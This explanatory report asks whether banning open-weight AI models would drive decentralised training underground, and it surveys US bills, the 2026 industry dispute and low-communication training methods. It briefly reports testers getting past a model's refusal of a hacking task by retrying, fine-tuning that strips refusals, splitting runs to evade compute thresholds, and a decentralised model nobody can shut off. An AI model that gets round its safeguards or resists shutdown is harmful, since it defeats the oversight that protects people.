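# Would a Ban on Open-Weight AI Models Push Distributed Training Underground?

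## What are open-weight models, and what would a ban on releasing them forbid?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access through a website or a programming interface, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because the developer may still keep the training data and code secret.

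During 2026, American officials and legislators considered several measures to restrict open-weight models, and people on both sides tended to call all of them a "ban". Some opponents argue that a ban would fail because hobbyists would pool their computers to train models out of regulators' sight. How plausible this is depends largely on the measure, since training a model at home would remain legal under several of them.

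### Weights, training and FLOP

A language model continues a text by calculating a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It splits the text into tokens, then multiplies and adds using numbers called weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training sets their values. The training program makes a prediction about a real text, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on chosen examples, which can teach a model a firm's vocabulary or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another.

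This work is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. A model with 10 billion weights and a trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. A good gaming graphics card performs on the order of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a single card at full speed would need about 19 years. A person who could not have trained this model alone can still run it comfortably at home, because inference takes roughly 2N, or 20 billion, FLOP per token, which the same card at full speed would perform in a fifth of a millisecond.

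Memory is the tighter limit on inference for home users. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. Anyone may download it under Moonshot's own licence, but in practice a hobbyist who wants to use it has to rent machines or pay a company that hosts it.

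Developers normally train a large model inside one data centre, where thousands of chips exchange results over very fast cables. Distributed training spreads one run over several sites, as when a company links two of its own data centres. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many independent owners and communicate over the internet. Underground training is deliberately hidden from the authorities. Volunteers who announce their run on a public website are not training underground, while a firm that trains secretly in a single warehouse is doing so without distributing the run.

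Governments worry about open weights because publication is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the benefits and risks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Users can host an open model privately, adapt it and rely on it staying the same, and some safety research needs access to weights. But the developer can no longer monitor use, ban abusers, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's testers met little resistance from the open models they tried. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by trying a few more times.

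### How far open models trail, and who makes them

By the newest general measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on a common index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's score stays fixed after release, so its lag grows with time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier (the highest level of general capability that any model has reached) could be longer but not shorter.

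The gap looks wider for hacking skill. AISI estimated in July that leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier, though AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. That is the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it is poor evidence that the gap has widened since July.

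Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, which is one reason to suspect that the shortest estimates understate the lag.

Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index at its launch. An American law on publishing weights would therefore have little power over the developers of the leading open models.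 It could still apply to American websites that host copies, such as Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, which hosts Kimi K3.1 Pro.

An older figure may be more relevant to hobbyists. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that still holds, a person with one good card can already run a model about as capable as the best closed models of late 2025, offline and unobserved.

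### Rules on publishing and exporting weights

No country has a general ban on releasing open-weight models in force in December 2026. In September, Hedlin described an American prohibition as a temptation to resist. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The existing proposals fall into five kinds.

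A release ban in the strict sense prohibits publishing the weights of some class of models. None of the bills described here does that for open-weight models as a category; the closest they come is a power to stop particular releases. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, open or closed, and place a duty of care on AI firms. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a rival draft circulated by Anthropic would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

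Under a ban that covered only release, a hobbyist could still download weights from foreign sites, run them, fine-tune them and train new models from scratch. Posting the resulting model would be illegal if it fell within the banned class. The rule would be harder to apply to collaborative training, because participants in an internet training run commonly send each other copies of the weights, or parts of them. Whether sharing a model with several hundred strangers counts as publishing it would depend on how Congress drafted the rule.

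Export controls can also restrict publication, as the ENFORCE Act, which Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024, would have done. Its sponsors were concerned about closed models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) explained that the Commerce Department had no clear authority over the transfer of AI systems, so a leading American company could sell its most powerful system to China without a licence. The bill (AGORA, *ENFORCE Act*, 2024) would have let the President require licences to export "covered artificial intelligence systems", a term that included weights. Because people abroad can download files from any public website, a developer would in practice have needed an export licence to publish covered weights openly.

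Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a system would have been covered if it showed, or "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", capabilities that pose a serious risk to national security. The examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, and evasion of human control. The definition did not depend on a model's size or training compute. A small model that a hobbyist trained from scratch would almost certainly not have been covered, but a fine-tuned copy of a powerful downloaded model might have been. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, objected that the definition was too broad.

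The bill would have left downloading, running and fine-tuning models at home legal, and generally training them too. But it would have let the President require a licence for exports and for "other activities" by Americans anywhere that might support the development or use of a covered system. Read literally, that could include contributing a computer to somebody else's training run. The last step shown in LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) is the House committee's approval of the bill, by 43 votes to 3, on 22 May 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

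### Rules on foreign models and on hosting

Because the best open models are Chinese, much of the talk in Washington has been about keeping them out. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* is the broadest attempt. Starting 180 days after enactment, Section 3 would prohibit importing into the United States any AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China". It would also prohibit exports to China. Wilful violators would face the criminal penalties of existing export law, which TechInformed (2025) put at up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual.

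TechInformed reported that the bill would forbid Americans to download models such as DeepSeek R1. That is the natural reading, since the bill's definition of technology includes software. But the text does not contain the word "download" or define importation, so the Commerce Department would have to settle in regulations whether downloading counts. The prohibition covers importing but not possession or use, so someone who had downloaded a Chinese model before the deadline could apparently keep running it. They could also train on American or European models without restriction.

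Two other parts of the bill would affect home training more directly. The definition of technology also covers graphics processors, memory and hard drives built for AI work, so the import ban would apply to Chinese-made hardware of the sort hobbyists buy. A separate section would forbid Americans to conduct AI research or development with Chinese companies, universities or laboratories, with fines for individuals of up to $1 million. An American who knowingly joined a decentralised training run with a Chinese university would break that rule regardless of the model's size or whether anyone published it.

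The bill has stalled. The tracker wtfvote.us (2025) lists it as S. 321 and shows only one action after its introduction on 29 January 2025, a referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Sanctions are a narrower way to pursue a similar end. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, supports H.R. 8283, a bill from April 2026 that would create a public list of foreign parties who extract capabilities from closed American models. Those listed would be eligible for sanctions and for the Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. Because the bill applies only to models built this way, an open model from a Chinese laboratory that had copied nothing would be unaffected, at least in principle.

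A rule could also apply only to companies that host models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, raised this possibility in June 2026, describing a rule under which the government approves certain models and companies may not host any others. Such a rule would not stop a hobbyist from downloading, running, fine-tuning or training a model. Its effect would depend on what "host" means. If the word covers only companies that run models for paying customers, home users would lose access to models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is too large for any home machine, but they could still use any model that fits on a graphics card. If it also covers websites that store the files, users would lose their usual source of open weights and have to share copies among themselves. The rule as stated would allow this, though it would be much less convenient.

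### Caps on training

All these measures leave most home training lawful, so the people doing it would have little reason to hide. A cap on training, however, would make training above the limit an offence in itself.

The strictest current proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In a statement from his office, Sanders said it aims to "ban the creation of systems that humanity cannot fully control". According to the sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the proposal would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has written its rules. People who violate it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

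The summary contains no provision on open weights. A closed model would be just as illegal as an open one, and a group of volunteers would have no exemption, since the penalties apply to "any person or entity". Openness does matter to the definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model is harder to keep outside that definition if its users are free to modify it.

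What a hobbyist could still do would depend on the threshold for "advanced" development, which the summary doesn't specify. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Legislators could use the same figure as a cap on training. The gaming card described earlier would need about 32,000 years to reach it, so a cap at that level would still allow anything an individual could do alone, as well as any pooled run smaller than tens of thousands of such cards working for a year. A much lower cap would cover more training runs, but enforcing it would require monitoring many more people.

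Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, when its full text was not yet public and its support was unclear (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He formally unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). As of December, it remains a proposal.

### The dispute of summer 2026

The argument over open weights became a public quarrel after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. According to the investor Tunguz, the launch was on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised to release the weights at the end of the month. According to Axios (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026), the model shook Silicon Valley because it performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

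The administration reacted within days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and raised the possibility of sanctions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List the year before. There were also reports that officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open models. All of these ideas concerned foreign models, and none would have forbidden Americans to publish weights.

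Opinion in the industry was more divided than it soon appeared. On 22 July, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, though an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, was among those who feared regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest firms from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers would lose access to the Chinese models they rely on.

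Two days later, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The signatories argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers control their own systems. They conceded "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition because defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. They also warned that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but the letter contains no prediction that training would go underground at home.

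More than 200 organisations signed, including Amazon, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which train models over the internet, also signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, a danger he considered the same whether or not the weights were published. His second was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He granted that open models may carry more of that risk, but argued that stopping American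 businesses from using them "does nothing to address this risk", because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also disputed the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and expected the opposite in biology.

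Critics saw self-interest in the call for mandatory testing, since a rich laboratory can afford it more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's answer was to exempt less capable models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), thought this exemption had the right structure but added that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. Mandatory testing can also become a release ban for particular models. If a model must pass before its developer may publish the weights, and it fails because users can strip out the safeguards, it stays closed. Amodei thought testing should decide case by case whether a model's weights can be released.

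Although Congress has made some moves towards restriction, a bill that advanced in September would promote the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

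## Why might a ban push training underground?

The prediction goes roughly like this. A government forbids companies to publish the weights of capable models. People who are used to running their own models still want new ones, and many of them have powerful gaming computers, so they link these over the internet and train the next model together. No regulator sees it happen, and stopping it would mean keeping watch over machines that ordinary people have at home. Broken into steps, the argument has five premises and two conclusions:

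1. Many people want models that they own, rather than access to a company's model.
2. A ban would cut off the supply of new ones.
3. These people have suitable computers and would pool them to train replacements.
4. The replacements would be good enough to be worth the effort.
5. Such training is harder for the authorities to see than a release by a named company.
6. So capability moves out of the authorities' sight.
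7. So regulators who want to enforce the ban must watch ordinary hardware.

Nobody seems to have published this whole chain starting from a release ban. The separate steps come from people who were arguing about other things, such as licences for AI developers or the power of large companies, and some of them reject steps that others rely on.

### Where the parts come from

The closest thing to a full statement of this argument is Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper. The white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developing the most capable models. Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that limits on training compute are "impossible to enforce" because people all over the world can join up and train a model together. He wrote that gaming computers use the same graphics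 processors as AI developers, that the world then had more computing capacity in gaming than in AI, and that gamers would only have to install a small program to take part. He admitted that such a campaign would be difficult to organise, but pointed to SETI@Home and Folding@Home, in which volunteers lent their computers to the search for alien signals and to research on proteins.

Howard thought training rules would not work without policing what citizens do on their personal computers. He quoted Yo Shavit, a co-author of the white paper who had studied monitoring devices built into chips. Shavit had written that "exhaustively enforcing" such rules through hardware would require this policing, which he called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

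This covers pooling, concealment and surveillance (premises 3 and 5 and conclusion 7). But Howard was arguing against controls on development, which would make unlicensed training itself an offence, whereas a pure release ban would not. He offered little support for premise 4, that the models would be good enough, beyond one start-up's decentralised cloud and some encouraging research. The argument also depends heavily on Shavit's word "exhaustively", because a government that wanted to catch only very large runs might never need to look at a gaming computer.

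In autumn 2024, officials were proposing that data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a regulated model. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, would determine which customers were checked. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI policy, objected in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that evaders would then know exactly how to conceal a run. They could split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among four data centres, each of which would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ applied site by site.

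Ball called this "decentralized training", but he mostly meant one developer using several data centres. He considered a version resembling Folding@Home unlikely, and noted that nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. His account is therefore weak evidence that hobbyists could train models this way. However, he came close to conclusion 6 when he warned that policymakers who try to control AI risk a "War on Drugs"-style dynamic that drives much of its development "into the dark". Ball now works at OpenAI and has become more critical of open models. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Ball described them in July as "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That view is compatible with his earlier doubts about enforcement.

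The founders of decentralised training projects do not want a few companies to control AI, whether or not open-weight models are banned. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* describes a network that joins gaming cards and data-centre chips to train "censorship-resistant" models, so that superintelligence does not belong to "a few corporations and oligarchs". Gensyn complains that only a handful of firms can afford to take part in AI development. The investor Brukhman (2026) argues in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that independent contributors are already a third competitor alongside the United States and China. All of them advertise their work, so they are evidence that people will pool computers, but not that people will do so secretly.

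The fullest argument from this group is by Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) expected companies to stop releasing models for free even without legislation, since a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model must eventually recover the money. He did not think volunteers could fill the gap, because even Folding@Home, at its peak in 2020, had less than a hundredth of the computing capacity that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Long would therefore pay contributors with a share in the model. The shares are worth something only if nobody can get a complete copy of the weights, so the model stays in pieces on the participants' machines, which run it jointly, and extracting it must take more computing than training it again. This is awkward for premise 1, because a hobbyist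 who joined in order to own a model would end up with a stake in a shared service.

Long also identified a danger in his own scheme, the "No-Off Problem". The model keeps running as long as enough participants' machines stay online, so no single person can shut it down. An outsider might still wreck a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad corrections, unless the network could check everyone's work efficiently. Long nevertheless expected decentralised training to reduce risk overall because the data and methods would be public, an advantage that underground training would lose.

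The popular version of the argument is the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which Scott Alexander attributed to supporters of open models in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). They mean that criminals will get open weights regardless of the law, while everyone else loses a means of defence. But criminals wouldn't need to train anything for this to happen, since they could keep using models they had already downloaded. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, also explained well why people want to own their models, which could make them "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs". However, he remarked in a footnote that people who have an open model today can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could. If he is right, premise 4 is doubtful.

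### Futility, perversity and excessive cost

Someone who says "a ban would never work" may be making any of three objections to reform that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). In a passage reproduced in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, he called them futility, perversity and jeopardy. Futility means that a reform will fail to "make a dent". Perversity means that it will worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Jeopardy means that it will do unacceptable harm by endangering an earlier achievement, which in this case would be the privacy of personal computers.

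Hirschman distrusted all three objections, finding them "stupefying, mechanical, hyperbolic, and often wrong", in the summary given by The New York Review of Books. His criticism is a reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't refute the objections, because some reforms do fail. *The Rhetoric of Reaction* on Kris Yotam's wiki quotes his advice to assess the risks of both action and inaction, and to remember that the worst is not always sure to happen.

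The claim that a ban would be futile requires the fewest premises. It can be true because premise 2 is false, as it may be for an American ban when the leading open models are mostly Chinese. Stout adds that anyone can copy weights at almost no cost, and that existing law offers weak tools. For example, putting a foreign company on the Entity List does not stop an American from downloading its public model. If these points are right, a ban changes little, and nobody has a reason to train a replacement. The usual case for futility therefore undercuts the prediction of underground training, which assumes that the ban cuts off supply. An opponent of a ban can fairly say that one or the other will happen, but not both for the same models. Where a ban does cut off supply, it is futile only if the people who lost access want replacements, train them, and get something nearly as good without the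 authorities stopping them.

Perversity needs all five premises and two comparisons besides. The hidden models must be more dangerous than the published ones they replace, and the added danger must exceed whatever harm the ban prevents. Hiddenness alone does not establish either. Developers cannot monitor the use of published weights anyway, so a ban would not take that away. What would disappear is a known developer, a release date, and a file that safety testers and defenders can examine. Against this loss one has to set the possibility that the hidden models would be much weaker. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that groups outside the frontier laboratories lack the computing power to build AI that improves itself. If so, the danger this writer considers most urgent would not move underground with the hobbyists. (The writer works for a company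 that serves open models.)

If each of the seven requirements had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, all seven would hold only about 21 per cent of the time. They are not really independent, since people are more likely to join a training run if earlier runs produced good models, so the figure could be higher. But anyone who believes a ban would backfire should still be fairly confident of every requirement.

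The academic paper *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) stops just short of the perversity claim. It argues that restricting access may "reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk", which leaves room for the risk to fall somewhat. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is decent evidence that people get around restrictions. But the smugglers were moving chips that already existed and the employees only had to open a website, whereas underground distributed training would require people to build a model with strangers. Gomes proposes putting monitoring into the chips themselves so that openness could continue safely. Howard saw surveillance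 of that kind as the reason to reject control altogether.

According to the excessive-cost claim, the less hidden training a government is willing to tolerate, the more machines it has to watch. The claim holds only if pooled training is possible, useful and hard to see, and if the government insists on catching nearly all of it. If a single hidden run could produce something catastrophic, even a few capable groups would be enough to justify searching everyone's hardware. The quality of the results also matters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training remaining far behind the frontier, because large data centres are easy to track. Any progress on premise 4 would make those proposals less adequate.

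### Would partial success be enough?

Supporters of restriction can accept much of this argument and still want a ban. Even if some people evade it, a ban can succeed by leaving fewer people with dangerous models, or by making them wait longer for less capable ones.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes this case most directly. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea", but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. He compares the outlaws slogan to the same argument about guns, and notes that governments prohibit guns, copyright infringement and child pornography although some people disobey. A person who wants a forbidden model has to find the file and a machine to run it on, and American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. MacCarthy predicts that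 dangerous models would go underground, and counts this in the ban's favour because ordinary companies and users would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

He overstates how much people depend on those companies. Users can send files directly to one another and run small models at home. His point is much stronger for the largest open models, which hobbyists can run only on rented machines. It also concerns how finished models circulate, not whether people would train new ones.

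Even some opponents concede that delay has value. Stout says that export controls at best "buy time", and that their value depends on how a country uses it. He cites research on a 2007 American rule that reduced China's imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms spent more on research and filed more patents. He thinks weights are far harder to control than physical equipment. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful about the controls if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

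The value of a partly effective ban depends on the harm. Fraud and routine hacking grow with the number of people doing them, so a ban that removed half the attackers' models might prevent substantial damage. One user could be enough to cause an engineered pandemic, and a ban that missed that user would only have delayed it. The delay could still help if developers used it to repair software or prepare vaccines. But people who go to the trouble of obtaining a banned model are more likely than the average user to have a bad reason for wanting it, so harm would probably fall by a smaller proportion than the number of users. A ban would also hurt defenders. Stout argues that local open models may be the only affordable way to provide services such as phishing detection on billions of devices.

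MacCarthy accepts that foreign developers are the main gap in enforcement, and wants the United States to seek China's cooperation. China might cooperate, since Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If both governments restricted open-weight models, a ban would be much more likely to shrink the supply, but it would also give hobbyists a stronger reason to train replacements than they have had so far.

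### What would confirm or refute each step

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People want to own models | Many run models on their own machines even when a hosted service is cheaper or better | Most reach open models through a hosting company and choose by price |
| 2. A ban cuts off supply | Capable new weights become scarce after a ban | Foreign developers keep publishing and copies keep circulating |
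| 3. They would pool computers | Public training runs gain many volunteers after a restriction, and the volunteers stay | Users keep their old models, fine-tune them or buy access to closed ones |
| 4. The results are good enough | A pooled run produces a better model than its members could already download | Pooled runs trail older open models |
| 5. The training is hard to see | Investigators fail to find a test run whose organisers are hiding it | Recruitment, payments or internet traffic give the run away |
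| 6. Capability moves out of sight | Capable models of unknown origin begin to circulate | Investigators can trace nearly all capable models to known developers |
| 7. Regulators must watch ordinary hardware | Home computers alone can train a model dangerous enough to regulate | Every run of that kind needs data-centre chips |

For premise 4, the comparison has to be with the models people already have, since a ban would not erase their copies. Those copies lose value only gradually. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open AI search system, explains that an organisation can keep using and fine-tuning somebody else's model after releases stop. The organisation reaches a "dead end" when it wants to rebuild the model with different data or a new design, because the developer may have kept the necessary materials secret. Demand for replacements might therefore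 be weak in the first months after a ban and grow later, so little activity in the first year would not refute premise 3.

It is also easier to find people who are enthusiastic about distributed training than people who can do it. In a Hacker News discussion from June 2026, *Dependents of an AI-megacorp for our "facts"?*, an anonymous hobbyist wondered whether restrictions on frontier laboratories would finally create interest in training on volunteers' machines. The same person called the project "astronomically difficult", mainly because home connections are too slow. One comment cannot measure demand, but a survey of interest alone would miss such doubts about feasibility.

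Growth in distributed training would not be evidence of hiding. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that large developers already spread single training runs over several data centres, and that more are doing so because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Showing that a ban had driven training underground would require finding people who began training secretly because of the ban, having previously trained openly or not at all.

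## How can one model be trained on computers scattered across the internet?

Home internet connections are far too slow for data-parallel training, the usual way to train one model on many computers. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut the traffic between computers by a factor of several hundred or more, though training becomes somewhat less efficient. Computers at separate sites can therefore train a model together, but the methods work much better with small models and well-equipped sites than with large models and single gaming cards.

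### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, every node holds a complete copy of the model. The nodes split a batch of text, and each computes a gradient from its share. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same correction, which keeps their copies identical. No node can start the next step until it has the average.

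Because the gradient is as long as the list of weights, large models produce enormous traffic. Epoch AI worked out an example using DeepSeek V3, an open model from late 2024 with 671 billion weights, and a typical home upload speed of about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each node sends its gradient and receives the average, at 32 bits per number:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

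DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. If each update required an 8-day exchange, the nodes would spend more than 5,000 years exchanging numbers. This estimate assumes equal upload and download speeds. Most homes download faster than they upload, but even instant downloads would only halve the total. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes over the same connections, the model could have at most about 600 million weights.

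Distance is a much smaller obstacle than bandwidth. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-weight model Nemotron-4 in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 graphics processors in each. Training ran at over 96 per cent of the speed Nvidia had measured in a single data centre. Companies that own data centres can pay for fast links between them, so they need the remedies below less than volunteers do.

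### Synchronising less often

The most important remedy is to let each node train alone for a long time before it compares notes with the others. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed the best-known version at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". Each round has four stages:

1. All k nodes start with the same weights, θₜ₋₁.
2. Each node takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and they leave node i with its own weights, θₜ,ᵢ.
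3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones, and the nodes average the differences.
4. An outer step uses this average to update the shared weights, which every node then copies.

The last two stages, in symbols, are:

Δₜ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ,ᵢ)

θₜ = OuterOpt(θₜ₋₁, Δₜ)

The average difference Δ is called the pseudo-gradient, or outer gradient. It summarises hundreds of steps, but OuterOpt, the rule that updates the weights, uses it as a gradient. The simplest rule would subtract Δ from the old weights, which gives the average of the nodes' new weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds so that progress in a consistent direction builds up.

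With 500 inner steps, the nodes in Epoch AI's example would synchronise 470 times instead of 235,000. That would cut communication time from 5,300 years to just under 11.

The method did surprisingly little harm to the models' performance. In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights first had some ordinary training, and then eight nodes trained it on web text for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same data and compute reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. A single node that did all the work in sequence reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

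DiLoCo probably beat data-parallel training because of the momentum in its outer step, not because its nodes worked apart. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, later found that the outer step improves training even with only one node. This suggests that the momentum more than made up for a small loss from infrequent communication. That loss grows as nodes take more inner steps between communications. In the original experiments, going from 50 inner steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent while cutting communication by a factor of 20. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better.

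Even so, DiLoCo alone does not make home connections fast enough to train the largest models. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 671-billion-weight model to find the bandwidth needed to keep processors computing half of the time. Data-parallel training needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 1.7, which is still 28 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example. The simulation assumes machines fast enough to finish a step in 20 seconds. Slower machines could use a slower link because they would have more time to send each update, but they would take longer to train the model.

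### Sending fewer bits

Nodes can also compress what they send by quantising it, which means storing each number less precisely. Prime Intellect used 8 bits per number when it trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet, and later experiments used 4. Compared with 32 bits, using 8 cuts the traffic to a quarter and using 4 cuts it to an eighth. (Epoch AI puts the saving at two to four times, which would be right for nodes that started from 16 bits.) Researchers have also tried a single bit per number, but nobody has shown that this works for large models.

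Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, either the largest changes or a random selection. DeMo, an optimiser from Nous Research, sends the largest changes first and lets small ones accumulate on the node until they are large enough to send.

Both methods throw information away, and the errors could add up over a long run. Error feedback prevents this. Each node remembers the difference between what it wanted to send and what it sent, and adds it to the next update. If C is the compression and e is the remembered error, then:

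sent = C(Δₜ + eₜ₋₁)

eₜ = Δₜ + eₜ₋₁ − sent

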